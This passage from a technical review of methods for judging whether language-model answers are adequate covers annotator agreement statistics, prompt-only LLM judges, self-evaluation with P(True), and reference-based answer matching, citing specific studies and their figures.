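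Some researchers use a different coefficient. *CQA-Eval* (2025), on multi-paragraph clinical answers, reports Randolph's kappa, which sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of possible labels. It would be 0.80 for both columns above. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) had two annotators rate a model's summaries of legal issues from 1 to 5, and most items received the same rating. The paper calls Cohen's kappa unstable in such conditions and relies on Gwet's AC2, which is less sensitive to lopsided labels. AC2 never fell below 0.93, even where the annotators gave exactly the same score only 64.3% of the time. *Automated Evaluation can Distinguish the Good and Bad AI Responses* (2025), which had medical students label answers to hospital patients' questions, emphasises raw agreement alongside kappa for the same reason.

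But the low kappa in the second column is also a warning, because the second annotator rejects only five of the ten answers the first rejects, compared with 45 of 50 in the first column. The annotators in the second column agree well about which answers are adequate but badly about which are inadequate, and a coefficient that stays at 0.80 doesn't show this. Publishing all four counts is safer, because readers can then calculate whichever measure they need. Having the counts matters more as models improve, because a larger share of their answers will be adequate and kappa will tend to fall even if annotators are as careful as before.

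### The case for treating disagreement as error

Annotation projects usually try to minimise variation between annotators because they assume each item has one true label. If that assumption holds, voting is very effective. If each annotator independently mislabels a share e of the answers, two annotators disagree on a share 2e(1 − e), so the 13.6% disagreement rate reported by Kamalloo and colleagues would correspond to an error rate of 7.3% each. The majority of three such annotators would be wrong only 1.5% of the time. Using the third annotator only for disputed answers gives the same result as collecting three labels for every answer, because a third vote cannot change the majority when the first two agree.

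There is good evidence that some disagreement is avoidable. Bulian and colleagues' raters were less confused once the question included the exact definition of equivalence. In HealthBench, a separate panel process had marked which conversations lacked context or were ambiguously phrased. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases from those conversations and in 13.2% of cases from conversations with no such uncertainty. Borgohain and Mariathas found a disagreement rate of 13.4% for conversations where only the medicine was uncertain, practically the same as for conversations with no uncertainty. So physicians seem to handle open medical questions consistently when they have the relevant information.

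Kamalloo and colleagues' three problem categories support the same conclusion. The written criterion in the previous section addresses all three, so it would probably settle many of their disputes before anyone had to vote.

However, the calculation for majority voting assumes that errors are spread evenly, and the annotators' errors were not, so voting would help least on the questions they mislabelled most often. If all 202 disagreements had come from a third of the answers, each annotator would have mislabelled 28% of that third, and a majority of three would still have been wrong on 20% of it.

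### The case for keeping several labels

Some researchers argue that some answers have no single true label. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, argues that the usual practice ignores genuine variation, which can arise because the judgement is subjective or because several answers are plausible. *Truth Is a Lie* (Aroyo and Welty, 2015) had already challenged the idea that each item has one truth. Borgohain and Mariathas summarise its argument as saying that disagreement comes from ambiguous content, underspecified guidelines and differences between annotators. Ilia and Aziz use similar causes, such as ambiguity and differing perspectives, to explain why people give different valid answers to the same prompt. Those causes probably also affect the people who judge answers.

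For example, the Thai examiners' scores on the contested answers fell into two groups with nothing in between, and each group followed from a defensible reading of the rules. Adding more examiners would show which reading is more popular, but not which is correct, because the rules are ambiguous.

When qualified annotators disagree about an answer, the majority label depends partly on which of them happened to label it. If 60% would accept the answer and 40% would reject it, a randomly chosen panel of three will reject it by majority vote about 35% of the time.

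Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, add that a single annotator may find both labels reasonable, which they call rating indeterminacy. Most annotation tasks force these annotators to pick one label, and people and models may choose differently. Suppose that 40% of annotators think only "adequate" is reasonable, 20% think only "inadequate" is, and 40% think both are. If people in the last group pick "adequate" three times out of four, 70% of the human labels will be "adequate". If a model's judgments of which labels are reasonable split the same way, but it outputs "adequate" only one time out of four when both are, 50% of its labels will be "adequate", and it will look stricter than the annotators even though it differs only in how it chooses between two reasonable labels.

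We cannot tell this from the forced labels alone, because the same 70% could come from annotators who all have firm views, 70% for "adequate" and 30% against. An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), proves that we cannot recover annotators' underlying views from forced choices, even when the annotators make no mistakes, unless the options cover every combination of labels that someone might find reasonable.

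### How to tell the two apart

The most direct test is to ask the same person again. People who contradict their own earlier labels are at least partly guessing, while a stable difference between two people needs another explanation. *CQA-Eval* uses repeated labels to measure how often experts agree with themselves. No HealthBench physician graded the same case twice, so the share of the 81.8% that comes from physicians being inconsistent with themselves is unknown and could be large. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists reviewed the same breast biopsies twice and repeated their own diagnosis in only 53% of cases of atypia, a borderline category.

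Asking annotators to explain their labels makes the test more informative, because an annotator can repeat a mistake. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and explained each label. At least a month later, they judged whether each explanation, including their own, made sense. For a pair of sentences about Jesuits in Asia, one explanation supported "follows" and four supported "contradicts". In the second round, even the annotator who had written the "follows" explanation rejected it, so that label counts as an error. If the writer and others had still found the explanation sensible, both labels would have stood. The method is slow, taking each annotator about 41 hours for 500 items, or nearly five minutes per item.

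A cheaper test is to add the missing date or context to the question and have annotators label the answers again. If they then agree, the missing information caused the original disagreement. The HealthBench comparison suggests that this would help, but it used different conversations, and physicians did not regrade the same ones with the missing information added. The marks for missing context also explained only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement, so most of the disagreement might remain.

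With enough labels per answer, researchers can also look at who disagrees with whom. Careless mistakes should be scattered, while different readings of a rule should put the same annotators on the same side each time, as happened with the Thai examiners. Two labels per answer are too few for this. Most HealthBench disputes are one vote against one, so they don't show which side is in the minority.

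The evidence suggests that each view explains part of the disagreement. Missing information and vague rules cause a good deal of it, and researchers can fix those. Some labels are plain mistakes. But the Thai results show that qualified people can also reach opposite verdicts for coherent reasons. No study here measures how much each cause contributes to disagreement over ordinary questions and answers.

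### What a classifier should match

If annotators disagree only because some of them make mistakes, each answer has one correct label, and the majority vote is the best available estimate of it. A classifier that differs from the majority then counts as wrong. But if several labels are reasonable, a classifier that agrees with the minority may also be right, and a better target is the share of annotators who accept the answer, or the set of labels they consider reasonable.

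The choice also changes the adequacy rate. Suppose three annotators label ten sampled responses. All three accept seven and reject one, and two of the three accept each of the remaining two.

| Rule | Estimated adequacy rate |
|---|---|
| Accept a response if all three annotators do | 0.70 |
| Average the share of annotators who accept it | 0.83 |
| Accept a response if the majority does | 0.90 |

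The unanimous rule suits uses where accepting a bad answer has serious consequences. The average estimates how often a randomly chosen annotator would accept a randomly chosen response. Researchers can calculate all three if they keep the individual votes, as with Ilia and Aziz's seven labels.

A single target can also lead researchers to choose the wrong classifier. Across 11 rating tasks and 9 commercial models, Guerdan and colleagues found that the judge selected using ratings where people had to pick one label sometimes performed up to 31% worse than the judge selected when people could give every label they found reasonable. Akarajaradwong and colleagues gave the 15 Thai essays to 26 language models, and none consistently graded the contested answers as the stricter examiner did. Researchers who chose the model that agrees best with the panel would therefore adopt the lenient reading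 without deciding to.

In that situation, the people who own the criterion can decide. If the Bar Council ruled that an answer without the decisive section earns at most 1 point, the lenient scores would count as errors from then on. Many gaps in a criterion for adequacy can be closed this way, and adding a rule takes less work than using a more complicated target. Keeping several labels makes sense for answers that are still disputed after the rules are clear, or when the aim is to represent people whose standards really differ.

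A labelling sheet can offer a "maybe" option for answers where both labels are reasonable. In simulations for the earlier version of their paper, Guerdan and colleagues found that collecting three labels per item instead of one improved the choice of judge more than any other change they tried. With a "maybe" option, one label per item worked as well as three without it. "Maybe" should be separate from the "abstain" option that Philipp and colleagues gave their physicians. Annotators abstain when they don't know enough to judge the answer, so a better-informed colleague can replace that label. A "maybe" from someone who understands the answer is a judgment that the classifier should be able to match.

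## Classifiers that see only the prompt and the answer

Once a system is in use, nobody has labelled its new answers or prepared reference answers for the questions it receives, so a classifier has to judge each reply from the prompt alone. Ilia and Aziz designed PROBAR for this situation. Their datasets include lists of plausible answers, but they withheld the lists from their adequacy classifiers and gave them only to the annotators and to a separate program that graded each model's greedy response. For reading comprehension, the classifiers also received the passage, because it is part of the prompt.

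To choose a classifier, Ilia and Aziz took 50 passages with ambiguous questions from Abg-COQA and sampled ten responses to each question from each of four OPT models, a family of language models from 2022. The models have 2.7, 6.7, 13 and 30 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Ilia and Aziz labelled all 2,000 responses by hand and compared 15 combinations of method and judge with these labels.

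### Entailment models

The simplest of these classifiers uses an entailment model, like the one that groups responses for semantic entropy, to check whether the passage implies the answer. A passage can only imply a statement, and an answer like "Green" isn't one, so a language model (Mistral 7B) first rewrites the question and answer as a sentence. The entailment model then gives a probability to each of three outcomes: the passage implies the sentence, contradicts it, or does neither. The classifier accepts the answer if the probability of implication is more than one half.

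Ilia and Aziz tried two entailment models, DeBERTa-Large and a version of RoBERTa-large trained on examples that people had written to defeat existing models. Both were far too strict. DeBERTa accepted between 30% and 36% of the adequate responses, depending on the OPT model, and RoBERTa accepted between 19% and 24%. For the largest OPT model, the adequacy rate was 0.53 based on the human labels, but would have been 0.20 based on DeBERTa's.

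The rewriting step may explain part of this. Its prompt contained the question and the answer but not the passage, so "What colour was it?" and "Red" could only become something like "It was red". The entailment model then had to connect "it" to one of several coloured objects in the story. Implication is also a stricter standard than plausibility, since a passage can make an answer reasonable without implying it.

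Entailment models have since done better on other kinds of text. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) linked each claim in an answer to evidence in its source and used a small entailment model to check the links. The entailment model found 92.7% of the errors that annotators had marked, while a language model shown the same source found 91.5%. The entailment model also raised a quarter fewer false alarms. On summaries, which paraphrase their source, its balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was 0.522, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

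### Prompted language models

The other designs ask a Mistral language model with 7, 12 or 22 billion parameters whether the answer is adequate. In the one-step version, the judge sees the passage, the question and the answer, and must reply "True" if the passage supports the answer (or, in another wording, if the answer is plausible given the passage) and "False" otherwise. In the two-step version, Mistral 7B first rewrites the question and answer as a claim, as it did for the entailment models. The judge then decides whether the passage supports the claim or, in a more permissive wording, whether the claim is consistent with the passage.

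Ilia and Aziz also tried adding an example to the two-step prompt, asking the one-step judge to write out its reasoning first, and replacing the entailment model with a prompted language model.

A program then searches each reply for the strings "true" and "false". If only one of them appears, that string is the verdict. If neither or both appear, the program drops the response from the calculation. If the judge accepts seven of ten responses, rejects two and gives an unusable reply about the other, PROBAR is 7/9 instead of 7/10. Dropping responses does little harm if unusable replies are rare and unrelated to adequacy, but a judge might produce more of them for borderline answers. The published rates imply that the program dropped 11 to 13 of every 500 replies when the judge wrote out its reasoning.

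The table gives the lowest and highest F1 across the four OPT models. The last row gives the F1 of a program that accepts every answer, calculated from the human labels.

| What the judge decides | Judge | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Passage implies the statement | DeBERTa-Large | 0.43–0.49 |
| Passage implies the statement | RoBERTa-large | 0.29–0.35 |
| Same, as a prompt with two possible replies | Mistral 7B | 0.62–0.67 |
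| Same, as a prompt with two possible replies | Mistral 12B | 0.55–0.66 |
| Same, as a prompt with three possible replies | Mistral 7B | 0.46–0.62 |
| Passage supports the claim | Mistral 7B | 0.63–0.69 |
| Passage supports the claim, example given | Mistral 7B | 0.60–0.66 |
| Passage does not contradict the claim | Mistral 7B | 0.61–0.69 |
| Answer is supported by the passage | Mistral 7B | 0.71–0.78 |
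| Answer is supported by the passage | Mistral 12B | 0.68–0.76 |
| Answer is supported by the passage | Mistral 22B | 0.65–0.73 |
| Answer is plausible given the passage | Mistral 7B | 0.53–0.76 |
| Answer is plausible given the passage | Mistral 12B | 0.70–0.78 |
| Answer is plausible given the passage | Mistral 22B | 0.68–0.75 |
| Same, with written reasoning | Mistral 12B | 0.52–0.65 |
| Accept every response | none | 0.53–0.69 |

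Rewriting the answer as a claim before judging it, as the two-step version does, lowered the score by 0.06 to 0.09 on every OPT model compared with a one-step version that used the same judge and standard of support. The example in the prompt also lowered F1 for all four models.

The largest judge, Mistral 22B, was no better than the smaller ones. When asked about support, it scored lowest of the three sizes on every OPT model's responses, mainly because it was stricter. It accepted 56% of the adequate responses from the smallest OPT model, while Mistral 7B accepted 74%.

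Written reasoning lowered F1 by 0.11 to 0.20. The string search could have caused part of the drop. If a judge writes "It is true that Angie sat in a blue chair, but the question is about the book" and never uses the word "false", the program counts the answer as accepted. The result is from 2024 and is probably weak evidence about newer judges, which developers have trained to reason before they answer.

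### How good the chosen classifier was

Accepting every response would give a higher F1 than either entailment model, and a higher one than written reasoning on three of the four OPT models. F1 alone is therefore a weak basis for choosing a classifier here. Ilia and Aziz chose Mistral 12B with the "plausible given" wording, and their published rates correspond to these counts, out of 500 responses from each OPT model:

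| OPT model | Adequate (human) | Accepted by classifier | False acceptances | False rejections | F1 | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7B | 181 | 205 | 69 | 45 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| 6.7B | 210 | 208 | 58 | 60 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| 13B | 235 | 257 | 70 | 48 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| 30B | 266 | 278 | 66 | 54 | 0.78 | 0.52 |

The judge's F1 rises with the size of the OPT model, but its kappa barely changes. The judge was no better at grading answers from the larger models. A larger share of their answers were adequate, and that alone raises F1.

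The classifier got between 114 and 120 of the 500 verdicts wrong for each of the four models. Its lenient and strict errors mostly cancelled in the averages. The largest gap was for the smallest model, where the classifier would have estimated an adequacy rate of 0.41 and the human labels give 0.36. Errors are less likely to cancel for a single prompt with ten responses.

These figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because Ilia and Aziz picked the best of 15 combinations and reported its score on the same labels they had used to pick it. The effect is likely to be small, since the runner-up (Mistral 7B, asked about support) had the same average F1 of 0.74. A larger concern is that only one of the two authors labelled each response, so we can't tell how often a second annotator would have agreed with the classifier on the roughly 118 errors per model. The ten responses to each question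 also share a passage, so the 500 labels carry less information than 500 unrelated ones would.

For general-knowledge questions, the judge was Mistral 22B, and Ilia and Aziz collected no human labels to check its verdicts. Their evidence that it worked is indirect. PROBAR predicted which greedy responses were correct better than the other measures did for three of the four OPT models, but another language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, had judged which responses were correct.

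### A classifier that accepts almost anything

Ilia and Aziz checked the classifier for next-word prediction by labelling 100 words according to whether each could continue one of five passages. The OPT models had produced half of the words from those passages and the other half from unrelated passages of the same length. The classifier's precision was 0.94 on the first half and 0.56 on the second, though the underlying counts are worse than these figures suggest.

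| | Words from the right passage | Words from an unrelated passage |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible, accepted | 44 | 25 |
| Plausible, rejected | 3 | 0 |
| Implausible, accepted | 3 | 20 |
| Implausible, rejected | 0 | 5 |

The classifier accepted 23 of the 28 implausible words, a specificity of 0.18. Its precision on the first half was high only because 47 of the 50 words were plausible. A program that accepted every word would have had the same precision. Five passages are too few for a reliable estimate, but the example shows why researchers need some inadequate responses in a labelled sample, even if they have to create them.

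### Asking a model about its own answer

The model that produced an answer can also judge it. Kadavath and colleagues introduced a method of this kind, P(True), in 2022. The model receives its own answer with a question about whether it is correct, and its confidence is the probability that it assigns to the reply "True". Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, calculated it as

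P(True) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(t − f))),

where t and f are the scores that the network gives to "True" and "False" as the next token. If t exceeds f by 1, P(True) is 0.73. The method is cheap because it needs only one token and no second model.

Ilia and Aziz adapted this method to judge adequacy. They showed each OPT model the passage, the question, ten of its own sampled responses (described as "brainstormed ideas") and one possible answer, then asked whether that answer was (A) plausible or (B) not plausible. The confidence was the probability of (A) divided by the combined probability of (A) and (B). PROBAR, which uses a separate Mistral model as the judge, generally predicted correct answers better. But the OPT models were at a disadvantage because they are trained only to continue text, while the Mistral judge was trained to follow instructions. The comparison therefore doesn't show that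 self-judgement is worse in general.

Yeom and colleagues tested P(True) on ten newer models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using questions and answers in six languages. The average AUROC was 0.82 on trivia questions, 0.80 on questions about particular cultures and 0.69 on multiple-choice exam questions. P(True) ranks answers fairly well, but its values are poor as probabilities. When Yeom and colleagues grouped answers by confidence, a group's confidence differed from its share of correct answers by an average of 0.27 to 0.37. Averaging P(True) over sampled responses would therefore give a poor estimate of the adequacy rate.

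The values also depend on details unrelated to the answer. One correct French answer got a P(True) of 1.00 when the instruction was in English or French and less than 0.001 when it was in Chinese or Hindi.

A more basic problem with self-judgement is that a gap in a model's knowledge can both cause a wrong answer and hide the error. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) found that language-model judges accepted incorrect responses more often when the responses were their own. The difference was particularly large when the judges had no reference answer or only their own answer as a reference.

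### Judges that cannot answer the question

Krumdick and colleagues also tested how a judge's verdicts depend on whether it can answer the question itself. Financial professionals wrote 160 difficult questions about business and finance, and the team added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an existing benchmark. Six models answered all 200. Three annotators graded each of the 1,200 responses and marked a response as wrong if any part of it was wrong. The team removed the 14% of responses without a clear consensus and compared the annotators' grades for the remaining 1,036 with the verdicts of five judges. Each judge wrote out its reasoning, and its verdict was the majority of five attempts.

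The judges had also answered the questions as candidates, so their verdicts could be split by whether their own answers were right. The figures are Cohen's kappa, measuring agreement with the human consensus when the judge had no reference answer.

| Judge | Questions it had answered correctly | Questions it had answered incorrectly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.13 |
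| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.18 |

On questions that the judges had got wrong, agreement was barely above chance. When the judges received a correct answer written by a person, kappa on the same questions rose to between 0.56 and 0.81, so the main problem was the judges' missing knowledge. It was not mainly that those questions are harder to grade, or that most responses to them are wrong, which would lower kappa by itself. Rewording the judges' instructions made no meaningful difference.

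These judges are all models from 2024. Newer models can answer more questions, which reduces the problem for a fixed set of questions, but researchers also tend to give newer models harder questions.

When these classifiers err, they are often too lenient. *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (Kranti and Vajjala, 2026) tested judges in three languages and found that they tended to credit incorrect answers when they had no reference. In some settings, adding a reference changed as many as 85% of the verdicts, and the changes generally agreed with a sample of human labels.

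*Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) reports a similar leniency in GPT-5.4, which graded a student policy assistant's answers from 0 to 2. The judge's prompt included a rubric, three graded examples and the text that the assistant had retrieved. For correctness, the judge gave an average score of 1.44 and people gave 1.24, with a kappa of only 0.14. For whether the retrieved text supported the answers, the judge averaged 1.67 and people 1.63, with a kappa of 0.40. A judge can assess support by comparing the answer with the retrieved text, since both are in the prompt, but correctness may depend on facts that are in neither.

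Not knowing the answer to a question can make a judge more lenient. Suppose a judge grades 100 answers, each to a different question. It can answer 60 of the questions itself. For those, 50 of the answers are right and 10 are wrong, and the judge makes the correct decision 90% of the time. For the 40 questions it can't answer, 10 of the answers are right and 30 are wrong, and it accepts 80% of each group because a fluent answer usually looks acceptable.

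| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Questions the judge can answer | 45 of 50 | 1 of 10 |
| Questions the judge cannot answer | 8 of 10 | 24 of 30 |
| Total | 53 of 60 | 25 of 40 |

The judge estimates an adequacy rate of 0.78, but the true rate is 0.60. Its specificity is only 0.38 because it fails on the same questions as the model it is grading. If the two models shared fewer weaknesses, more of the wrong answers would be in the first row, where the judge detects them. This is a reason to choose a judge from a different model family, though models trained on similar text may have many of the same gaps.

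A judge that is confident in its own wrong answer makes a different error. It may reject correct responses and accept those that repeat its mistake. The judge's own knowledge can interfere even when it is given a reference answer, a problem that *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) investigates.

### Scores instead of verdicts

Some judges give a score that researchers convert into a verdict with a cut-off. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judges on responses to 5,000 prompts and found that their scores changed from one run to the next. It also found that the scores clustered near the top of the scale, because most responses look good when a judge sees them one at a time. With clustered scores, a small change in the cut-off can greatly change the estimated adequacy rate. If 40% of responses score exactly 8 out of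 10, raising the cut-off from 8 to 9 lowers the rate by 40 percentage points.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues set a threshold of 9 out of 10 for grammar, meaning and overall quality. Under this rule, Qwen3.5-35B's verdicts on 100 pieces of open-ended text matched human labels 80.9% of the time, with an F1 of 0.80. Much of the text was stories, jokes and poems, which a judge can usually assess without knowing obscure facts. The rubric also penalised missing spaces and non-English characters, which are easy to detect. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well the same judge would do on questions of fact.

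### When checking is easier than answering

A judge does not always need to be able to answer a question to judge answers to it. Finding two prime numbers whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, but confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. Many other requests are also easier to check than to fulfil, such as writing a poem in which every line begins with the same letter. Open-ended questions can be easier to judge than to answer well, because the judge only has to recognise that one answer is acceptable, without thinking of others. A judge can also reject some wrong answers without knowing the right one. For example, "Library books come in many colours" does not answer "What colour was it?", whatever colour the book was.

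Questions of fact offer no such shortcut if the judge has to rely on memory, because confirming who won a minor prize in 1962 requires the same knowledge as naming the winner. Judges can also grade poorly when they are able to answer the question. In Krumdick and colleagues' study, judges reached a kappa of only 0.23 to 0.61 on questions they had answered correctly, probably in part because one mistake anywhere in a long response made the whole response count as wrong.

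A judge that is also given a relevant passage can look up what it does not know. Kumar and colleagues at the company Hosho found that Claude Haiku 4.5 answered a set of questions with an accuracy of 0.45 without the relevant material and 0.95 with it. A judge with the right passage will therefore seldom face a question it could not answer itself.

They also measured how much seeing a source document helps a judge. On a collection of claims that annotators had checked against source documents, three judges had a balanced accuracy of 0.57 to 0.59 when they saw only the claim, and 0.78 to 0.80 when they also saw the source. Seeing the source made a larger difference than the choice of judge, even though the most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest.

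In one of their examples, a user asks what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and a system replies that the passages it retrieved do not give enough information. A judge given only this reply found nothing wrong in three attempts. When also given the passages, the judge flagged the reply because one passage puts the cost at $100 to $300 per square foot.

Kumar and colleagues found that a judge given only the most relevant 11% of the source text kept 98% of its ability to find errors. Giving it a plausible but wrong document of the same length raised false alarms from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. In another test, asking the judge to cite a numbered sentence for each complaint reduced false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88 per answer.

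When no such source exists, researchers can still find out in advance where a judge is likely to fail. Kranti and Vajjala recommend testing what the judge knows about the task and comparing its verdicts with and without reference answers on a small sample. If many verdicts change, the judge needs references or a correction for its errors.

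## Classifiers that compare answers with references or facts

A classifier that can't answer a question can still grade responses to it if it has a correct answer or a source that contains one. The simplest classifiers only compare text, so they accept a right answer only when its wording is close to the reference answer. Models trained to detect equivalent answers accept some rewordings, and language models accept many more. A language model that also receives retrieved facts can accept right answers that are missing from the references.

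### Matching characters and words

Exact match accepts a response only if it is the same as a reference answer. Programs usually ignore capital letters, punctuation and articles such as "the".

Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It applies the F1 formula for classifiers to words, taking the harmonic mean of the share of the response's words that are in the reference and the share of the reference's words that are in the response. If the reference is "infrequent rain" and the response is "rain", the shares are 1 and 0.5, and token F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.5 / (1 + 0.5) = 0.67, although the response is wrong. The response "0.5–1.4 m" scores 0 against the reference "50–140 cm", although the two ranges are equal.

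Bulian and colleagues found that a sizeable share of answers in every token F1 range above zero were equivalent to the reference, so a low nonzero score doesn't necessarily mean an answer is wrong. Scores also depend on how many references a question has. One question-answering system had an average token F1 of 73.3% with one reference per question and 80.8% with all available references (three on average), while people accepted 83.3% of its answers.

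Containment accepts any response that includes a reference answer, which suits models that reply in full sentences. It still rejects "September 8, 2010" if the reference is "8 September 2010". Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) point out in *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* that it can also accept a response that mentions the reference answer only to deny it.

Exact match worked tolerably well while systems copied short phrases from passages, but it became unreliable when language models began to answer in their own words. In 2023, Kamalloo and colleagues compared it with human judgements of answers from 12 systems. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, scored 12.6% by exact match and 71.4% by human judgement. When its prompt included 64 example questions and answers to show the expected format, it scored 33.9% and 75.8%. With these examples, it ranked first of the 12 systems by human judgement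 but second to last by exact match. For the ten older systems, exact match scores were 13 to 22 percentage points too low.

Kamalloo and colleagues read the 493 correct answers that exact match had rejected. About half meant the same as the reference, 21% answered questions with many possible answers, and 15% were more or less specific than the reference. The remaining 14% were rejected because of ambiguous questions or wrong references. A better way of comparing text would not help when the reference is wrong, as it was for the largest ethnic group in Mexico, where the stored answer was "K'iche" instead of "Mestizos".

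Exact match rejects many correct answers from newer models too, even when the answers are short. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, asked two recent models for concise answers and had people label 141 of the answers correct or incorrect. Exact match rejected 48 of the 115 correct answers (42%) and accepted none of the 26 incorrect ones. Containment rejected 19 of the correct answers and accepted two incorrect ones. A text match is therefore good evidence that an answer is correct, but the lack of a match is weak evidence that it is incorrect.

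### Trained equivalence models

The classifier BEM learned which differences in wording matter from 9,090 pairs of answers, using Bulian and colleagues' ratings of whether the answers were equivalent. It is a version of BERT, a small language model from 2018. From the question, the reference and the response, it estimates the probability that the response can replace the reference.

On separate test data, BEM agreed with the human raters 89.7% of the time. Token F1 agreed 76.0% of the time with a cut-off of 0.5, and 82.9% with a cut-off tuned on the training data. Exact match rejected every pair because the dataset contains no exact matches, so it agreed with the raters only on the 54.7% of pairs that were non-equivalent.

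Including the question raised BEM's accuracy from 89.3% to 90.7% on one system's answers, but adding the passage as well lowered it to 89.5%. Bulian and colleagues suggest that too few training examples depended on the passage for BEM to learn how to use it.

BEM also did well on a different set of questions, agreeing with the researchers in 87% of 300 cases. But those answers were also short phrases copied from passages, and BEM does much worse on sentences written by language models. Feng and colleagues tested it on answers from five systems, four of them language models. Wrong answers received an average score of 0.40 out of 1 from BEM and 0.32 from PEDANTS, the classifier that Li and colleagues built around quiz rules. Both were better at recognising right answers, which they scored at about 0.84 on average.

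Newer trained judges, such as xVerify (2025), are designed for the long outputs of reasoning models, where a grader first has to find the final answer. How it does this can change the results. In *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025) applied five extraction rules to the outputs of five reasoning models on a multiple-choice exam. The smallest of three Qwen3 models came first under a rule that looked for phrases like "answer is X", but the middle-sized one came first under a more flexible version of that rule. A rule that took the last single capital letter as the answer once picked up the "C" from a unit of measurement.

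Jo and colleagues propose giving the model its own reasoning back, followed by the word "Answer:", and grading the short reply. This raised measured accuracy by 1.2 to 5.0 percentage points over the best answer-extraction rule for each model, and the Qwen3 models then ranked in order of size. In 300 cases where the rules and the new reply disagreed, the new reply matched a human reading of the output far more often. However, the new reply sometimes differs from the answer the model had explicitly given, and in those cases an adequacy rate calculated this way would be based on text that no user saw.

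### Early language-model judges with references

A language model can compare a response with a reference without any special training. Kamalloo and colleagues gave InstructGPT the question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and asked "Is candidate correct?" InstructGPT wrongly rejected 149 of the 493 correct answers that exact match had missed, while BEM rejected 217 of them and GPT-4 rejected 137.

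The automated judges were less reliable with wrong answers that sounded authoritative. People rejected 86 of InstructGPT's answers, and 47 of these contained details that no source supported. InstructGPT accepted 30 of the 47, BEM accepted 18 and GPT-4 accepted 9. InstructGPT was grading its own answers in this test, and its grades gave an accuracy of 77.1%, compared with 71.4% from the human grades.

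Wang and colleagues made a larger comparison in the same year. They collected answers from five systems, labelled them by hand and published them as the EVOUNA dataset. The table shows how often each grader agreed with the human labels on questions that people had typed into Google. The judge was GPT-3.5, the model that Kamalloo and colleagues call InstructGPT. BERTScore measures how similar two texts are, using a language model's internal representations of their words.

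| System that answered | Text match | BERTScore | GPT-3.5 with references | Second human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD (short answers) | 89.7% | 75.1% | 93.6% | 96.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 84.8% | 69.5% | 84.1% | 96.8% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 80.3% | 72.8% | 82.2% | 95.6% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 82.5% | 76.0% | 80.9% | 96.6% |
| Bing Chat | 82.3% | 67.5% | 69.5% | 95.5% |

The language-model judge was clearly better than text matching only for FiD, an older system that gives very short answers. Text matching checked whether FiD's answers were identical to the reference, and whether the other systems' answers contained it. The judge did worst on Bing Chat's answers, which contained a lot of extra information. Asking the judge to reason step by step raised its agreement on these answers from 69.5% to 80.4% but lowered it on FiD's from 93.6% to 90.2%.

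BERTScore did worst for every system. Two answers can be similar in most respects but name different people, and extra detail lowers the similarity score of a correct answer.

GPT-3.5 also made a kind of error that text matching can't make. When the question was who had been the first chief minister of West Bengal, it accepted a response that named Bidhan Chandra Roy, although the reference answer was Prafulla Chandra Ghosh. Wang and colleagues suspected that it had used its own knowledge and overlooked the reference.

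### Matching with newer models

Newer language models are much better at judging whether an answer matches a reference. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) took questions from multiple-choice exams, removed the options and had models answer freely. A second model then checked each response against the correct option. The researchers instructed it to judge only whether the response matched, not whether it was correct. A match had to contain at least as much information as the reference, and numerical answers could differ by less than 1%.

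The first test used mathematics problems, because a program can reliably compare two expressions and provide the true labels. Chandak and colleagues measured agreement with these labels using Scott's pi, which is like Cohen's kappa but calculates chance agreement from the average of the two judges' acceptance rates. DeepSeek V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, reached 0.98 with the reference answer and 0.72 without it. A Qwen3 model with only 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97 with the reference, so access to the reference mattered far more than the judge's size. Scores from the original multiple-choice format reached only 0.26, mostly because models picked the right option for problems they couldn't solve without the options.

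For questions with answers in words, two of the paper's authors, who could search the web and use calculators, graded about 800 responses from four models on each of two exams, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond. Given reference answers, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters agreed with the two graders almost as much as they agreed with each other, and larger DeepSeek and Llama models were within the range of agreement between the graders. Judges without a reference agreed with the graders much less. For the two strongest of these judges, more than 80% of the errors were accepting wrong answers.

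These results apply to a favourable set of questions. Chandak and colleagues kept only those that both graders considered specific enough to answer without multiple-choice options and that had a single right answer, which would have excluded a question such as "What is a date?" This left 493 of 800 questions from MMLU-Pro and 126 of 198 from GPQA-Diamond. The graders and the matchers also compared responses with the same references, so a wrong reference would have led both to the same wrong judgement, which would have counted as agreement. The study did not test whether a model could get a matcher to accept vague responses or responses containing several answers.

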